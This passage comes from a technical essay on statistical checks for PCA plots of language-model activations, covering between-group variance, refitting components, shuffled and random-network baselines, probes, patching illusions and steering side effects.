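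Authors also leave out details that they don't think of as choices. Noël compared 12 versions of one published method that differed only in such details. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the comparison between models scored 0.526 with the version held fixed and 0.041 once Noël allowed for the choice of version. Releasing code and data makes these details available. Noël could reanalyse two published studies only because their prompts, directions and scores for each layer had been released.

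### The between-group share of a component

This share is the variance of the groups' mean coordinates on a component (weighted by group size) divided by the variance of all the inputs' coordinates on that component. It equals the R² from predicting an input's coordinate from its group label.

In the two-coordinate example with equal numbers of English and Japanese prompts, the pooled PC1 has a variance of 8.2, and the difference between the language means contributes 8 of it. The between-group share is therefore about 98% for PC1 and zero for PC2. If the caption gave both shares, readers could see that the horizontal axis is almost entirely a language axis, and that the opposition it shows between politeness and formality may not exist within either language.

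Geneticists who combine cells from several laboratories use the same calculation to look for differences between batches. *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* multiplies each component's share of the total variance by its R² and adds up the products:

total batch share = Σ (variance explained by component i) × R²ᵢ

For the two languages, this gives 0.82 × 0.98 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.80. A paper should report the figures for each axis along with this total, because the total doesn't show that all of the language difference here lies on one axis.

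A share well above zero can arise by chance when there are many small groups. With n inputs in k groups that don't really differ, the expected share is (k − 1)/(n − 1), which is 9.5% for 200 prompts on 20 topics. A high share isn't a problem when the study is about the difference between groups, as Srivastav's is. A low share rules out only the groups the researcher has labelled.

A paper that uses a probe should also report how much of the variance in the probe's target lies between groups. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reanalysed a well-known finding that probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from Llama-2's activations. The probes for Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.88. But 96% to 97% of the variance in these coordinates lies between countries, so a predictor that knew only each place's country would reach 0.96 to 0.97. Within countries, the probes'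 predictions correlated only 0.35 with true latitude and 0.23 with true longitude.

The activations contain more local detail than the original probes recovered. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict and trained new probes on the rest, which raised the within-country correlations to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probes probably did worse because they were trained on the merged data, where placing a town in the right country reduces the error far more than ordering towns within a country.

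### Refitting the components

The researcher reruns PCA without each group in turn, and once more with the same number of inputs from every group. The paper reports how far each plotted component turned and whether its rank changed. In the example with equal shares, leaving out the Japanese prompts turns PC1 by 90 degrees. If only 3% of the prompts were Japanese, leaving them out would change little, but equalising the shares would turn PC1 by 90 degrees.

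The group means and covariance matrices are enough to compute the pooled covariance for any mixture without running the model again, so a paper could also report the share at which PC1 switches direction (5.3% in the example). Readers with a different mixture of prompts could then work out which direction to expect for PC1.

Components also turn by chance. For normally distributed data, the typical random angle between PC1 and its true direction, within the plane of the first two components, is about

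√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂) radians

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest variances. With 200 inputs, this is about 6 degrees for variances of 10 and 5, but 38 degrees for variances of 10 and 9. To see whether a particular group matters, the researcher can compare the effect of leaving it out with the effect of leaving out random sets of inputs of the same size.

If the components rotate under both, the individual axes mean little. *The curse of isotropy* (2023) shows that when two components have equal variances, no amount of data makes them stable, and recommends interpreting the subspace they span instead. This approach may suit arousal in Hollowell's emotion maps, which moved between PC2 and PC3 depending on the list. Principal angles can then show whether the subspace is stable.

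Refitting the PCA with one group left out at a time cannot reveal that an axis depends on the prompt template if every group uses the same template.

### New inputs on the original axes

A researcher can also keep the original mean and components, run new inputs through the model, and compute what share of the variance in the new activations lies along those components. The researcher then needs to compare this share with what the same number of components would explain if fitted to the new activations.

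In the example, the pooled PC1 explains 82% of the variance in the merged prompts. In a new set of English prompts, it would explain 10%, while the best single axis for that set would explain 90%, so the pooled axis describes English prompts poorly. A low share alone would not show this, because the new inputs might vary in so many ways that no axis could explain much. Lu and colleagues' role components explained 19% to 34% of the variance in ordinary chats, which would be easier to judge next to the best possible figure for those chats.

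### Shuffled data and random networks

Parallel analysis is the standard test of whether a component explains more variance than expected by chance. The researcher shuffles each coordinate separately across the inputs, which preserves its variance but breaks its correlations with the other coordinates, and runs PCA on the shuffled data. After many repetitions, a component passes if its variance exceeds, say, 95% of the values from the shuffled data.

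Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that in certain high-dimensional models this shuffling procedure reliably selects the large components but misses smaller ones. A very strong component also raises the variance of the shuffled data, so weaker components don't stand out from it. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) addresses this by removing strong components before testing the rest. This matters for activations like those of GPT-2, where a single direction can dominate. Shuffling also works poorly when some inputs are much noisier than others. To address this, *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) keeps every number in place and flips its sign at random.

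Parallel analysis doesn't catch errors from merging groups. In the two-language example, both coordinates have a variance of 5, so ordinary shuffling produces two components with variances near 5. The pooled PC1 has a variance of 8.2, so it passes easily. The test correctly detects that the coordinates vary together, but they do so because the languages differ.

Shuffling within each language is a better test. It keeps the language means and destroys only the relationship within languages, so the shuffled components have variances of about 9 and 1. The pooled PC1 has less variance than its shuffled counterpart (8.2 against 9), while PC2 has more (1.8 against 1). The component to examine is therefore PC2, along which politeness and formality rise together.

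Other comparisons replace the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social emotions in a dead fish. The paper's equivalent of the fish is a BERT model with random weights, run on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's principal components still correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. About one in 20 comparisons will pass that test by chance, so a standard correction for multiple comparisons easily avoids this result.

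A second experiment in the paper is more worrying. Probes on a trained BERT model predicted sentiment much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reset copies of the network. The likely reason is that random layers still pass on information about which words a text contains, and words such as "awful" say a good deal about a film review. Guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for a claim about what the model has learned. With B random networks, the p-value is

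p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

so 20 networks are enough to reach 0.048.

The paper also suggests comparisons that take less work, including a random rotation of all the activations. Rotation doesn't work for a PCA plot because it leaves every distance and variance unchanged, so the new plot would be identical to the old one apart from arbitrary signs.

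Fixed word vectors are a good baseline for plots of concepts. They record only which words tend to occur together, and no network processes the text. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over short stories about 12 emotions, written without naming the emotion, and could tell each emotion from the other 11 with an average AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A language model's emotion map is evidence of further processing only where it outperforms this baseline.

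### Separation in the full space

If a straight line separates two groups in a PCA plot, the groups are also separable in the full space, because the plot is a linear projection of it. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full space. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) therefore shows PCA plots but bases its claim on a probe that uses every dimension. *Representations in Motion* (2026) likewise uses PCA only for illustration and computes angles in the full space.

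The usual procedure is to train a probe on all the activation coordinates and test it on held-out inputs, with shuffled labels as a control. When the data fall into groups, the test should also leave out whole groups and report the AUROC within each one. A random split can hide a failure to generalise. Under random splits, the representations that Barenholtz tested predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.48 to 0.89. When Barenholtz held out one continent at a time, all of them did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates. This test is harsh, because a probe that has never seen an African place has to extrapolate beyond the coordinates in its training data, but it is appropriate for a claim that a model contains a world map.

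### Choices made in advance

Before looking at the activations, researchers can write down the groups, the contrast sets, the layer, and the result that would count against their hypothesis. Without such a plan, they have a lot of room for choice in the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested conclusions about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task, under different defensible analyses, and reports that the conclusions flipped at a rate of 73%. Standardising the most influential choice, the metric, would lower that rate by only 14 percentage points.

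The choice of contrast set can also change the conclusion. Barenholtz describes a "pain direction" that Tagliabue and colleagues computed from language models. Its cosine similarity with the direction for fear was 0.12 when the baseline included frightening sentences, and 0.58 when both directions used the same neutral baseline. A researcher who chose the baseline after seeing these numbers could report either that models distinguish pain from fear or that they largely don't.

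Two recent studies of representation geometry show how such plans work. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) separates predictions made before scoring from exploratory analyses and from statements first made after the result was known, and lists every prediction that failed. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the opposite of its prediction about Gemma, and because its decision rule was fixed in advance, the outcome could not be reinterpreted.

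Choices planned in advance can still be poor. For example, a study might plan to use only one framing of "being evaluated", when Noël estimates that about nine are needed.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

All these checks concern the inputs and the activations, so none can show that the model uses what appears in the plot. Two models could be identical up to layer 20, with later layers that use PC1 in one model and ignore it in the other. They would have the same layer-20 activations on every input, and therefore the same plots.

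PCA and similar methods, applied to one layer at a time, may find features of the activations instead of features of the model, because some of the structure in activations comes from the data. If two input variables always lie on a curve, the curve will appear in the activations even when the model treats the variables as unrelated.

A network's computation can also produce directions that don't affect its output. Suppose a tiny network receives a number x drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and outputs its absolute value. One hidden unit equals x when x is positive, the other equals −x when x is negative, and each is zero otherwise. PC1 is the difference between the two units, which equals x and explains 80% of the variance. PC2 is their sum, which is the network's output and explains the other 20%. A researcher who kept only PC1 would therefore keep a direction that has no effect on the output.

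The top principal components can also miss features that a trained network uses. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a model used both an easy and a hard feature of its inputs. Keeping only the top two components preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

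Despite the general worry, activations are a sensible place to start, because everything that later layers compute about an input depends on the activations they receive. Researchers can supplement them with information about how each direction affects the output. A description in human terms can also be useful even if the model divides things up differently. For example, if later layers use colour and shape separately, a method that finds "red square" and "blue circle" still gives a person some idea of what the model represents.

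If researchers need the later layers to pick out the right directions in a layer's activations, then the activations alone seem insufficient for understanding the layer. The raw list of neuron values is also a complete description of the layer, and nobody finds it sufficient. How much this matters depends on the use. A monitor that flags suspicious replies can rely on a direction that the model doesn't use, as long as the direction keeps tracking the behaviour on new inputs, but a claim about how the model reaches its answers needs an intervention.

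### Steering and ablation

Besides steering, researchers test whether a model uses a direction with ablation, which removes the direction, and patching, which replaces its value with the value from another input. In the tiny network, each of the three methods would show that PC1 has no effect on the output. In a real network, however, an ablation may change nothing because other parts of the network compensate, so the absence of an effect is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction.

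The effect of patching a direction can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes an illusion that can arise from two unrelated directions. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 for input A and −1 for input B, but no later layer uses it. A second coordinate is zero for every input, but changing it would change the output. A researcher patches the diagonal direction between the two, (1, 1)/√2, from A into B. The projections of A and B onto this diagonal differ by √2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to B. B moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer zero.

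The patch changes the second coordinate, which changes the output by switching on a dormant pathway that neither input uses. A researcher could mistake this for finding where the model stores the difference between A and B. Makelov and colleagues found such directions in GPT-2 by searching for ones that changed the output when patched. They test for the problem by repeating the patch with only the part of the direction that can affect later layers. In the example, that part is the second coordinate, which is zero for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

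Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects good explanations. In the toy network that Makelov and colleagues used, one hidden unit plainly carries the signal. When Wu and colleagues applied the test to that unit, only 20% of its effect remained, so by this test it would be an illusion too. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. In the relevant layers of GPT-2, patching produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of these problems right. Makelov and colleagues measured the average shift in the model's preference between two answers, which can be large even when the top answer stays the same.

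The example shows that a successful patch can mislead, though Wu and colleagues are right that the test alone can't identify an illusion. Principal components are less exposed to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect, because a coordinate that never varies has zero covariance with every other coordinate, so no component with positive variance can include it. The risk returns when a researcher steers so strongly along a component that the activations leave the range that ordinary inputs produce.

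An average effect can also hide reversals. If steering raises the probability of the intended answer by 20 points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the rest, the average gain is 11 points. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a steering vector that worked smoothly on average in a dataset about gun rights but had the opposite effect on a significant fraction of examples. It also describes a feature that seemed important for a whole sentence-completion task but was involved in only one of the task's two variants. The note recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, and warns against trying many explanations for the variance or removing examples until it shrinks. Reporting the effect separately for groups chosen in advance avoids both practices.

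Finally, steering along a direction can change several concepts besides the intended one. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models. Most of the resulting features responded to only one concept. They then steered with the best feature for each concept and divided its effect on that concept by the sum of its effects on the others. The average of this selectivity score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Spread over seven to nine other labels, each side effect would on average be about half as large as the intended effect.

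When Mueller and colleagues steered with two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Two directions can therefore act independently while each still changes several concepts. The experiment used simple artificial sentences and measured the effects with probes at the last layer, so the side effects may differ in size in natural text or in the models' written output. Even so, it shows that we can't assume steering along PC1 will leave the concept on PC2 unchanged just because the two directions are at right angles.

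### Plots that only suggest hypotheses

Applying all seven checks to every plot would be a mistake. A researcher may look at dozens of plots in a day to decide what to test next, and a false lead at that stage does little harm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations, and Lan and colleagues think a young field benefits from starting out flexible.

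Papers could use different standards for different purposes, following an example from brain imaging. *CONFIRM* (2026) sets a light standard for exploratory screening, another for studies that combine several small samples, and a full one for confirming a claim. Researchers choose the standard before they see the results. The system stores the outcome of every check, so readers can apply a stricter standard later without repeating the analysis.

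For an exploratory plot of activations, a reasonable minimum would be to describe the inputs and report how much of the variance along each axis lies between groups. Both take minutes, and readers can't work out either from the plot. But a plot that begins as a suggestion often ends up as evidence in a paper's abstract, so a paper should report more when more of its claim rests on the plot. A paper that names an axis from the plot alone needs nearly all of these checks. Gurnee and colleagues needed few of them for their curve of character counts, because they tested with interventions whether the model used it.
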